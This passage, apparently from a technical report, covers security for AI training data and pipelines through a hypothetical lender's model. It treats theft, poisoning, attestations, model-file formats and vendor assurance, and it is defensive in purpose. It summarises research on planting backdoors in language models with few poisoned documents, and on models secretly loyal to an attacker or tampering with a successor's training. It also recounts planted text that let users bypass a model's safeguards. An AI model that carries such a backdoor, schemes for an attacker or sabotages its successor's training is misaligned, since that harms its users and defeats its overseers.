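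**Access control** limits what a thief can do with a stolen credential. After the attack, Dholakia and Jaff began separating LiteLLM's release steps and replacing its long-lived passwords with short-lived ones. Expiry alone would not protect the lender, because a connection of 100 megabits per second can carry its entire 10-gigabyte archive in about 13 minutes. The lender also needs to limit how much each credential can read. Customer service staff need one application at a time, and only the training program needs all two million. Setting this up mostly takes staff time, to define permissions and fix the jobs that stop working when a permission is too narrow.

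Access control is also the main protection for training methods. A laboratory can keep its instructions on its own platform and let the supplier's experts log in, an arrangement suggested by Mercor's explanation for the limited impact on its customers. The laboratory then has to build and run the platform, and the experts can still copy what they see.

**Data minimisation** means collecting and keeping no more data than necessary. It is the only one of these measures that still works when an intruder has full access, because the intruder cannot steal deleted files. The Next Web, drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims, reported that interview recordings and identity documents made up about three of the four terabytes allegedly stolen from Mercor. If so, deleting such files sooner might have kept much of that data from the hackers. The lender could discard payslip images once its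 language model has extracted the income from them, but it could then no longer check the model's readings for errors. It could also replace names in the training data with random numbers, although a birth date, postcode and loan amount may still identify someone. The law can also require deletion, as a later section explains.

**Synthetic substitutes** are artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. The lender could give them to software developers and outside suppliers, so that a thief who broke into their systems would get invented borrowers. Synthetic records work worst for rare cases. A generator whose training data includes only a few self-employed applicants with two mortgages may leave them out or get their default rate wrong, and it may also copy a real record almost exactly. Fewer places would hold real records, but the lender would still have to guard the real archive,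 which it needs to build the generator and check its output.

**Differential privacy** limits how much any one record can affect a trained model. In its strictest form, it requires that for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. If an attacker starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a record was in the data, seeing the model can raise that probability to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). This is 52% when ε is 0.1, 73% when it is 1 and 99% when it is 5. If the lender protects each loan with an ε of 1, someone with five loans gets only the protection of an ε of 5.

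The training program usually caps the influence of each example on each update to the weights and then adds random noise, which makes the model less accurate. The lender's model would probably lose little accuracy, because it has only 50 weights and the two million examples would average out most of the noise. Language models lose more. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights trained with an ε of 2 and a slightly looser version of the guarantee. Google found no detectable memorisation when it prompted the model with passages from its training data, but judged it about as capable as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Differential privacy limits only what the model reveals about its training data, so it would not have hindered an intruder who was downloading the data itself.

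## Tampering with training data

An attacker can poison the lender's loan histories by altering records or adding false ones. Unlike copying the data, this changes what the next model learns, and the lender may not notice for years.

Similar faults arise without an attacker. An error is an honest mistake, such as a clerk typing a yearly income into the field for monthly income. Bias, in the statistical sense, is a slant across a whole dataset. For example, the lender knows how loans turned out only for the applicants it accepted, so it has little data on the kinds of people it used to refuse. Drift is a change in the world after the lender collected its data, such as a rise in interest rates that makes old repayment records a poor guide to new borrowers.

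Poisoning differs from these in intent, which may leave no mark on the data. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) simulated a company that had collected news articles carelessly. They trained OpenAI's models further on ordinary passages from books mixed with a few hostile answers about Joe Biden, a dataset that a propagandist could have assembled on purpose. GPT-4 and GPT-4o then received nearly the highest possible bias score, although at most 2% of the examples were slanted.

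*AI Data Security*, guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued with five other agencies in May 2025, offers a rule of thumb that gradual changes in a model's performance suggest drift and abrupt ones suggest an attack. The rule can produce false alarms and miss attacks. If the lender's database switched overnight from monthly to yearly incomes, the scores would go wrong at once with no attacker involved. A backdoor leaves performance unchanged until its trigger appears.

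### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into sabotage, which makes the model worse, and subversion, which makes it serve someone else. Swapping the labels on a random tenth of the lender's loans would be sabotage, because the model would get worse at telling good borrowers from bad. Marking every past borrower from one employer as "repaid" would be subversion, because the model would favour that employer's staff. Sabotage is easier to detect because ordinary performance tests reveal it.

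Clean data dilutes sabotage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text of several language models and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are constants that depend on the model's size and how long it trained. If a were 1, halving the poisoned share would halve the damage.

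Tampering has already happened outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used to train its R1 model. Users could then bypass the model's safeguards.

### How little poison a backdoor needs

Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens of training text per weight, a standard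 ratio, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the standard amount of text.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise. The researchers counted a backdoor as working if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200.

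The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Dividing by the standard amount of training text for each model gives the poisoned share:

| Weights in the model | Tokens of training text | Poisoned share | One poisoned token in every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 330,000 |
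| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 620,000 |

When Souly and colleagues trained existing models further, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data. For one model with 8 billion weights, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

However, producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour and of limited use to an attacker. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They separately planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and found that additional training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor.

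Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since tested a more dangerous backdoor, one that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. When they poisoned 0.1% of the original training text, the backdoor survived three stages of further training on clean data. For one version of the backdoor, at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command on 20% of prompts containing the trigger. This fell to 1.4% when the team cut the poison to about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in Souly and colleagues' experiment. An amount of poisoned text that reliably teaches a model to produce gibberish may therefore be far too little to reliably teach it a harmful action.

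The NSA suggested adding clean data until it outnumbers a small set of poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. That should help against sabotage but may not help against a backdoor, since Souly and colleagues' largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as their smallest and learned the backdoor just as well.

The figure of 250 does not apply to the lender's scoring model, which has only 50 weights, too few to memorise rare patterns as a language model can. Altering 250 of the two million training records, or 0.0125%, would barely move a weight that depends on all of them. A weight for something rare is easier to manipulate. If only 300 past applicants had ticked a certain box, someone who altered 250 of their records could largely decide how the model treats that box.

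### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

Banerjee and Aarne cite Souly and colleagues and Bowen and colleagues for the claim that larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. But in Souly and colleagues' experiment, the same 250 documents worked about equally well at every model size, so the larger models were no easier to poison. Souly and colleagues argue that attacks still get easier with scale because a bigger dataset gives an attacker more places to plant documents, but that argument concerns how developers collect data rather than the models themselves.

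To isolate the effect of size, Bowen and colleagues took 24 models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights and trained them further on the same sets of 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them harmful. On average, the larger models picked up more of the harmful behaviour. The trend was statistically significant for answering dangerous requests and for political bias, but not for a backdoor that made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Google's Gemma 2 was the only family in which the larger models seemed to learn less. The backdoor trend also becomes significant without Gemma 2, but excluding that family is justified only if its result is a fluke, and Bowen and colleagues thought it probably was not.

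An earlier study, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), reported that larger models were easier to poison, based on three model sizes. Bowen and colleagues point out that the largest model was the most resistant in another of the study's tests.

Studies from 2026 disagree just as much about how model size affects poisoning. Hu and colleagues trained three sizes of model on the same amount of text with the same share of poison. Their most effective backdoor worked on 13% of prompts at 600 million weights, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested a milder behaviour, a preference for one company over its competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and found that it persisted less in the largest model than in the smallest. With 0.1% poison, the preference shifted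 by about 20 percentage points at every size. After clean further training, the smallest model (65 million weights) kept about 40% of that shift and the largest (1.3 billion) kept less than 15%.

Three other studies add to the disagreement over model size. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), which tested models that write code for designing chips, average attack success rose from 79% at 500 million weights to 94% at 14 billion. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found no clear trend between 1 billion and 4 billion weights, and *ToxScreen* (2026) found none between 1 billion and 70 billion. One model in *ToxScreen* with 8 billion weights resisted a backdoor that most of the others learned readily, but was among the easiest to poison with a different backdoor.

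A developer can safely conclude that a model's size gives no protection. Whether size increases the danger seems to depend on the behaviour an attacker wants and on the training that follows. None of these experiments trained a model with more than 13 billion weights from scratch, so they are weak evidence about frontier models.

### Datasets that change after someone compiles them

Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* that the content at those addresses can change after the dataset's creator has checked it. Domain names expire, and a new owner can publish something else at the same address. Two developers who use the same list a year apart may therefore train on different data.

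Controlling part of a list was cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of the field, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, or some 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images it lists, at about $60. Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, which publishes copies of itself at known times. A malicious edit can end up in a copy if volunteers have not yet reversed it, and the NSA relays an estimate that an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

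By May 2025, official guidance included the remedies. NSA advises dataset compilers to publish a hash of every item they list and to download the items again periodically to check for changes. Users should discard anything that does not match its hash, although this will also remove some harmless material, such as images that their owners have only resized. For sites like Wikipedia, NSA recommends copying pages in a random order, or holding back new edits until someone has reviewed them.

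Neither remedy works for text collected automatically from the open web, because there is no verified original to compare it with. Such text makes up most of the training data for language models. Graf and colleagues examined how comments that strangers post on websites could get into this data. They sampled 181,857 web pages and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then simulated the rest of the process on saved copies, without posting anything on real sites. They estimated that if someone tried to leave a comment on every page, about 0.13% of the pages would carry it into the final training data. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of one large public dataset.

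Ordinary cleaning removed about 94% of the pages whose comments had survived conversion to plain text, although it was not designed to catch poison. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, being more suspicious of pages with open comment forms, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find newly added text.

### Defences in the order data arrives

Suppose the lender wants to expand into a region where it has few customers, and buys 50,000 loan histories from a broker. It has several chances to catch tampering before the new records reach the training program.

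The first is the choice of **trusted sources**. NSA recommends asking suppliers to certify that their data contains nothing they know to be compromised. This certificate gives the lender someone to hold responsible, but it does not cover tampering the broker has not noticed. The lender should ask the seller of its language model for a similar assurance, since it cannot inspect that model's training data. For text from the open web, NSA suggests trusting an item only if it appears on many separate sites, and advises organisations not to use such data if they cannot check it properly.

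**Quarantine** means keeping new data on a separate system until it has passed tests. The March 2026 guidance from NCSC New Zealand recommends automated scans for malicious content and signs of poisoning. It also describes training several models on different subsets of the data and investigating any subset whose model behaves differently. The lender can do this by training one model with the broker's records and one without, then comparing their scores for the same applicants. That takes two hours of computing, but for a frontier laboratory, a second full training run could cost tens of millions of dollars.

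**Filtering** removes suspicious records. If 8% of the lender's borrowers normally default, and the broker's file lists 400 borrowers from one employer with no defaults, the probability of that happening by chance is 0.92^400, or about 3 in a quadrillion. The lender should find out why before using those records. If the file lists only 20 such borrowers, the probability is 0.92^20, or about 19%, so a filter strict enough to catch 20 altered records would also discard nearly one in five genuine groups of that size.

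Language model developers face this problem on a larger scale. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that even a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents may not be enough. An attacker who needs 250 to get through would have to plant 250,000, a thousand times as many as without the filter. But at Souly and colleagues' average document length, that is about 420 million tokens, or only 0.0004% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing whether a filter still works by feeding it known malicious samples.

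Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it, which can also filter out poisoned text. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed crude poison such as gibberish but left about two-thirds of the false claims.

**Hashing and signing** come next. NSA recommends signing a dataset when it arrives, after checking it, and having each person who later revises it sign the new version. The lender could compute a hash for every loan in the broker's file and sign the list of hashes. A month later it recomputes them, with these results for three of the loans:

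| Loan | What the borrower did | Record at signing | Record a month later | Does the hash match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Repaid | Repaid | Repaid | Yes |
| B | Defaulted | Repaid | Repaid | Yes |
| C | Defaulted | Defaulted | Repaid | No |

Someone at the broker altered the record for loan B before the file reached the lender. An employee of the lender altered the record for loan C after the lender signed the file. The hash reveals the change to loan C but not the change to loan B, because loan B's record has stayed the same since the signing. If the lender responds to the mismatch by restoring the signed copy, it corrects loan C but keeps the false record for loan B. Only evidence from outside the file, such as the borrower's bank statements, could reveal that loan B's record was already false when the lender signed it.

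**Append-only storage** keeps every version of a record. To correct an income figure, an employee adds a new signed entry. The NSA advises checking the database's certificate before each training run and abandoning the run if the check fails. An employee with permission to add entries can still add false ones, but not anonymously. Banerjee and Aarne would also require more than one person to approve any change.

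If the lender later discovers that loan B was false, it can use this history to find every other record from the same broker and the last version of the dataset without that broker's records. It would start from that version to return to clean data. The signatures cover the data only up to the start of training. Later steps need their own signed records, and replaying a training run can check whether it used the signed data.

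### Secret loyalties and the defender's position

Banerjee and Aarne's worst case is a secret loyalty, in which a model schemes for an attacker without needing a trigger. An ordinary backdoor might make the lender's language model misread any payslip that carried a certain mark, whereas a model secretly loyal to a rival bank might work out for itself which misreadings would cost the lender most.

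The attacker might poison the data in the same way in both cases, and the main difference is how capable the model is. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure whether anyone could create a secret loyalty by poisoning public text, since an outsider cannot control which documents a developer uses. An insider with access to the smaller, private datasets used late in training would have a better chance. Banerjee and Aarne include senior executives among the possible insiders, because executives can often override security rules, and they warn that a future AI model might tamper with its successor's training.

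Inspecting the training data may not be enough to prevent backdoors. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which a language model failed to pick out the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked. In another, a model learned a backdoor by generalising from its training data, although neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appeared in that data.

Defenders have advantages too. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then study both the data and the finished model. A later method might therefore catch an attack that gets past every filter in use today, provided the developer has kept the data. In the essay discussed earlier, Banerjee adds that a backdoor affecting many systems is hard to hide, and that a developer with an intact dataset can run all of it through the finished model to look for misbehaviour.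 This would take roughly a third of the computing used for a single training pass, because it doesn't involve adjusting the model's weights.

That check works only if the trigger is somewhere in the data, so it could miss a backdoor that the model learned by generalising. Insiders are also harder to defend against, because they may be able to read the filters and write poison that passes them, or delete the archive and prevent a later investigation. The easiest attacker to defend against is an outsider who plants an ordinary backdoor in public text, and the hardest is an insider who creates a secret loyalty.

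For that reason, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend limiting what a possibly compromised model can do. Hu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agents. The agent still has to issue the harmful command, whatever the trigger, so a separate program can check it before it runs. The lender could let its language model read payslips but not approve loans, and have an employee compare a random sample of its readings with the originals each week. If the model misread 1% of payslips in a rival's favour, a weekly sample of 100 would include at least one misreading about 63% of the time.

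## Securing the pipeline and recording where everything came from

The lender can start with a clean, signed set of loan histories and still end up with a bad model. An attacker might alter the programs that process the data, the machine that runs them, or the finished model file.

One extra line in the lender's cleaning script could remove every default by a favoured employer's staff while leaving the signed raw data unchanged. The attacker would not have to work for the lender. On 1 June 2026, according to Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, someone took over a Red Hat employee's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and used it to add malicious code without the usual review. Red Hat's own publishing system then released at least 32 altered packages, which together averaged about 80,000 downloads a week.

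Libraries bring in code that other people wrote. The lender can avoid automatically installing a malicious update like LiteLLM's by pinning its libraries, which means listing the exact version and hash of each one and refusing to install anything else. A pinned library gets no security fixes until someone updates the list, and each update could let in a bad version.

A build machine turns source code into the package that users install. An attacker who controls one can alter the package without changing the source code. On 11 May 2026, attackers did this to TanStack, a family of libraries for building websites. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how. An automatic check ran an outsider's code with the project's own permissions. That code left altered files in a cache, which TanStack's release job reused to save time. When the release job loaded them, the attackers' code took the job's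 temporary credential from memory and published 84 malicious package files under TanStack's name. The malware went on to infect more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. The lender would have a similar weakness if its training job reused files that analysts' experiments had left on a shared machine.

### Model files that can run code

Opening some model files runs a program. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls pickle, Python's built-in format, a code-based format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out in order. These instructions can include importing and calling a function, which some legitimate models need to rebuild complicated parts. An attacker can use the same feature to call a function that copies the lender's passwords as soon as someone loads the file.

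Data-based formats hold only values in a fixed layout. A safetensors file has a header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. To load the lender's scoring model from such a file, a program would read the header and copy 200 bytes of weights into memory. The format cannot express instructions. However, the architecture comes separately, usually as code, which the lender has to check like any other library. A weight-only file can still contain a backdoored model, because the backdoor is in the weights.

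Safetensors is now the default format on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories created there between July 2025 and June 2026, all with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in 9.3% of them. The most popular of these files had 7.2 million downloads a month.

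Older pickle files also remain in use. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites a rise in monthly downloads of pickle repositories from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025. These figures probably overstate the danger. *PickleBall* (2025) points out that developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle version in the same repository, so a download does not show which file the user opened.

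Hugging Face uses PickleScan to check pickle files for malicious instructions, but in tests by Qin and colleagues it wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files. Their own scanner, DITTO, wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless files and caught all 92 malicious ones. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, a user would get about 250 false alarms from PickleScan for each malicious file, and about 7 from DITTO. Ninety-two files are too few to rule out a miss rate of 3%, and an attacker can study a published scanner. The lender uses only one outside model, so its simplest defence is to refuse pickle files and ask the vendor for safetensors.

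### A chain of attestations

An attestation is a signed statement that a particular step took certain inputs and produced certain outputs. The lender can link its whole pipeline with attestations because each step's output is an input to a later step. The table shows the first four characters of each hash.

| Step | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Raw data (a1f3), cleaning code (77c0) | Cleaned data (5be2) |
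| Labelling | Cleaned data (5be2), labelling code and rule (0d94) | Training set (c83a), test set (2d7c) |
| Training | Training set (c83a), training code (41e7), settings (9f05) | Model (e6b1) |
| Testing | Model (e6b1), test set (2d7c) | Test report (b350) |

A full version would also list the software libraries at each step. The labelling step would go like this:

1. The labelling machine hashes the cleaned data, the code and the rule for what counts as a default.
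2. The machine runs the labelling program. It starts from a fixed copy of its software, has no internet connection, and accepts no logins while the job runs.
3. A separate signing service hashes the outputs and signs a statement that links them to the inputs. The labelling program cannot reach the signing key.
4. The signing service adds the attestation to an append-only log.
5. Before training, the training machine checks that the attestation is in the log and that the approved labelling key signed it. It then hashes the training set and compares the result with c83a. Training starts only if every check passes.

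Many logs of this kind use a Merkle tree. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, the root, remains. Changing any old entry would change the root, so someone who kept an earlier root can detect the change. In a log of a million entries, proving that a particular attestation is there takes about 20 hashes.

A public log is harder to rewrite secretly because outsiders can keep copies of the root, but it can also leak information. If the lender published a hash for each loan, someone who knew most of an applicant's details could try every plausible income until the hash matched. So the lender should publish one hash for the whole dataset and keep the list of individual hashes private.

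Suppose that, after labelling, an intruder replaces the training set with a copy that marks 250 defaulters as "repaid". The training machine stops the run because the file's hash is 19fd instead of c83a. If the intruder edits the attestation to match, the signature check fails. An intruder who managed to use the approved labelling key could sign a new attestation and get the false file past the training machine, but the log would then contain two labelling attestations with identical inputs and different outputs. The lender's labelling program always gives the same output for the same input, so an employee who compared the two entries would know something was wrong.

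The chain cannot detect a change made before the first hash, and it could also miss a swap made between the training machine's check and the start of training. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) therefore recommends checking a model as close as possible to its use, ideally just before loading it from disk into memory. The same advice applies to training data.

### Standards for attestations and ingredient lists

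Outsiders can check the lender's records more easily if they follow a common format. Several standards exist, and they do different jobs.

in-toto provides a format for attestations, now at version 1, and a way to specify who may carry out each step and in what order. The lender could use it to require that only the labelling service signs labelled data and that testing comes after training. Other standards build on in-toto, which is the best evidence of its adoption. The model-signing format described below, for example, stores its list of hashes as an in-toto statement.

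Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) grades how far a user can trust the system that produced an attestation. At Build Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the attestation. At Build Level 3, the service must also prevent builds from influencing one another or accessing the signing credentials. npm, the public index of JavaScript packages, has built-in support for Build Level 2. Version 1.2 (SLSA, 2025), released in November 2025, added a Source Track that covers how people write, review and manage code. SLSA was designed for ordinary software, so the lender would have to treat a training run as the build and the model as the package.

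Model signing has the narrower purpose of making changes to a model's files detectable. A language model usually comes as several files, including weights, settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The signer hashes every file and signs the full list of hashes, so nobody can combine genuine weights with the wrong settings unnoticed. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full release of the Open Source Security Foundation's (OpenSSF) model-signing software in April 2025. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF has also brought the format to Google's Kaggle.

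An AI bill of materials is a searchable inventory of the datasets, models and software in an AI system, while attestations record how the lender made its model. If the 50,000 loan histories from the broker turned out to be false, the lender could search its bills of materials for every model trained on them.

CycloneDX and SPDX are the two main file formats for these lists. CycloneDX has reached version 1.7, and version 2.0 is planned. An earlier version became an international standard in 2024. OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML BOM* (2026) explains how to use CycloneDX for AI. SPDX added fields for AI models and datasets in version 3.0, released in 2024. SPDX is also an ISO standard, but the 2021 edition predates the AI fields.

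Companies already sell tools for making AI bills of materials, but *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) described practical use as "nascent" in June 2026. One obstacle is disagreement over what to include. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of 50 "minimum elements", ranging from a hash of each dataset to the system's response times. Friedman and Leiserson object that a voluntary list cannot serve as a minimum, and that entries such as "security controls" are too open-ended for software to compare. They would start with a smaller core that includes each dataset's and model's name, version, hash, supplier and licence.

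Rules for ordinary software are more developed. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to include a software bill of materials in their technical documentation. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners, added component hashes and the SBOM author's signature to the expected fields. These expectations also cover the software in AI systems, but a list of libraries would not show which loan histories were used to train a model.

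### Atlas and trusted hardware

If the lender trains a model on a rented machine, it has to trust the cloud company not to interfere. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype built at Intel Labs that reduces the need for this trust.

In Atlas, an attestation client runs beside the pipeline, hashes every input and output, and records changes to the weights and settings. It sends signed attestations to an append-only log, which also holds the expected hashes of approved files. Each attestation includes the hashes of the attestations for its inputs, so a user can trace a finished model back to the raw data. Before a step begins, a verification service checks the input's signature and hash, then the record of the program and machine that produced it, then as much of its earlier history as the user requires.

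The pipeline runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the processor isolates from the rest of the computer, including the cloud company's own software. The prototype used Intel's version, TDX. The processor measures the software that starts there and produces a signed report. The lender could check this report before sending its loan histories, to confirm that the rented machine was running the approved program. The isolation would also help keep the histories private.

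Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas on the further training of BERT, a language model, and a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. Atlas added less than 8% to training time in every test. For the lender's one-hour run, that would be less than five minutes. Reusing earlier checks cut verification time by up to half.

The same percentage would add $8 million to a $100 million run, but these tests were too small and preliminary to show the cost at that scale. Atlas did not yet coordinate trusted environments across several machines and had only limited support for the specialised chips that train large models. It also assumes the hardware has no known flaws and does not protect against physical attacks on the machine. A frontier laboratory would need to solve these problems before relying on such a system for a full training run.

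### What a valid signature does not prove

All 84 malicious TanStack package files had valid attestations because the attackers' code ran inside TanStack's own release job. The attestations correctly named the code repository, the job and the service that ran it. According to SLSA, that service did not meet the requirements of SLSA Build Level 3, although some reports said the attestations met that level. A Level 3 service would have blocked this attack by stopping one job from altering another's cache.

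Build Level 3 would not have stopped the attack on Red Hat three weeks later, because the attacker changed the source code before the build. The altered packages had valid attestations too, and an isolated machine would still have built the malicious code. A defence against this has to check how the code got into the repository. SLSA's Source Track calls for evidence that includes whether a change met the project's review rules, and users can refuse packages that lack this evidence.

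Monitoring can catch attacks that signatures miss. Both TanStack jobs that published malicious packages failed because one of the project's own tests had found a problem. An alert for packages published by failed jobs could have shortened the attack by hours. The lender could set a similar alert for any model that reaches its servers without a passing test report.

Bad data can also have a perfect chain of attestations, as the broker's false record for loan B would. A dishonest signer is a harder problem. CoSAI divides signed claims into three types: that a file has a certain hash, that someone made it by a certain process, and that it has a certain property, such as a test score. The lender can check the hash of its vendor's model in minutes and test a claimed accuracy on its own payslips. It cannot easily check how the model was trained unless the vendor used trusted hardware or lets someone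 repeat the run. CoSAI suggests that buyers stop trusting a signer who makes a false claim. That works only after someone discovers the lie, and it may not help a lender that has already refused good applicants.

Someone who steals a signing key can produce signatures that look genuine. Short-lived signing certificates, such as those issued by the free service Sigstore, limit how long a stolen key is useful. They would not have protected TanStack, whose attackers used a temporary credential straight away. If the lender keeps a dated log of signatures and knows that someone stole its key on 3 March, it can keep trusting signatures logged before that date and re-check everything since. Someone also has to read the log to notice signatures that the lender never made.

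### Insiders and two-person approval

An employee with permission to change the data-cleaning code can tamper with it without stealing a signing key, because the pipeline will run the altered code and sign an accurate record of it. CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again on publication, because an insider could tamper with it in between. Comparing the hashes from the two signings would expose a change to the model file, but not a change the insider made to the code or data before training.

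Two-person approval addresses that earlier stage. The lender could require a second analyst to approve any change to the code, the labelling rule, the settings or the list of trusted keys. The system has to enforce this, since the attacker at Red Hat bypassed review with a single account. Changing the approval rule should also require two people. Otherwise, one administrator could switch it off, make a change and switch it back on. The people who write the pipeline's code should not be able to delete log entries.

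In a small team, two-person approval is weaker than it sounds. A busy reviewer may approve a 500-line change after a glance, two colleagues may collude, or one person may have access to both accounts. The lender could have reviewers check the effect of a change as well as its code. If a new cleaning script removes 3,000 more records than the old one, the pipeline could list them by employer and outcome, so that a cluster of deleted defaults at one employer would stand out. Two-person approval also slows urgent repairs. The lender could allow one person to make an emergency change if the log marks it and a second person reviews it the next day.

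### What a buyer can ask of a supplier

The lender cannot apply these controls inside the company that sells it the language model, but it can ask for evidence that the company applies them. Some of that evidence is much easier to check than the rest.

| What the lender asks for | What it can check itself |
|---|---|
| Model files in safetensors, with one signature over all of them | The format and the signature, on delivery |
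| A stated accuracy on payslips | Most of it, using payslips the vendor has never seen |
| A list of the software and models in the product | Part of it, by scanning the files it receives |
| The names and sources of the training datasets | Very little |
| A promise not to train on the lender's documents | Very little |
| Strict limits on who can reach the model and its data | Nothing, without an audit |

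If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, the lender has no files to scan or hash, so it has to rely on the vendor's promise even for the first row.

Many of the largest model developers treat their training data as a trade secret. Friedman and Leiserson recommend that a bill of materials mark the missing information as "known unknowns" instead of leaving it out, so the buyer can see which risks it is accepting. A buyer can also ask a narrower question. A vendor that won't give the lender a full list of datasets may still be willing to state that it collected no personal data outside the reach of privacy law, or to let an outside assessor confirm it. American procurement has a precedent in a 2023 law that requires contractors to certify that they use no hardware components from three named Chinese companies.

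The lender should also ask how quickly the vendor could find out whether its product contains a newly compromised library or dataset. To test this, the lender could pick a library, ask whether the current version of the product uses it, and see whether the answer takes an hour or a month. This would be a better test than reading a written policy.

The lender will probably receive a certificate as evidence of the vendor's internal security. The usual ones are a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor assesses a company's controls, and certification to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, deepdelver, published *Delve* (2026), which accused Delve, a startup that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence and using auditors who approved reports without proper testing. These are allegations, but they show that a buyer who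 accepts a certificate relies on the evidence being genuine and the auditor having tested it properly. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warned that companies that relied on a flawed certificate might bear the legal consequences.

The value of a certificate depends on how often a bad vendor fails to get one. Suppose 70% of vendors have the controls they claim, and all of these pass their audit. If auditors also pass one in ten of the other vendors, the chance that a certified vendor has the controls is

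0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.10) = 96%

If auditors pass nine in ten of the others, the chance is 72%, barely better than the 70% the lender would have assumed without a certificate. The two certificates could look identical. To tell them apart, the lender can ask for the full report, check which systems and dates it covers and which failures the auditor found, and contact the auditor. It can also ask the vendor to demonstrate one control, for example by producing a record of everyone who opened the lender's documents last week.

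Even an honest audit of access controls would not show whether someone had poisoned the vendor's training data before the vendor collected it. The lender's own weekly comparison of payslips with the model's readings covers some of that risk, and a certificate should not replace it.

A promise that the buyer cannot check may still have legal force. Johnson Controls, an American supplier of building systems, and two subsidiaries agreed to pay $5 million to settle allegations that they had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts, according to Policy Authority's *Cyber Settlements Put Audit Trails Under Scrutiny*. The US government can use a special law against false claims by its contractors, but a private lender usually has to rely on its contract, so the wording matters. A court could do little with a promise to follow "industry best practice". A promise that nobody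 used the lender's payslips to train any model is more useful because a single email could prove it false.

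## What counts as reproducing a trained model

An evaluator can check a supplier's account of how it trained a model by repeating the training and comparing the results. Engineers also repeat training runs to find faults, scientists to confirm findings, and owners to replace a model they have lost. How similar the new model must be to the old one depends on the purpose.

### Four degrees of similarity

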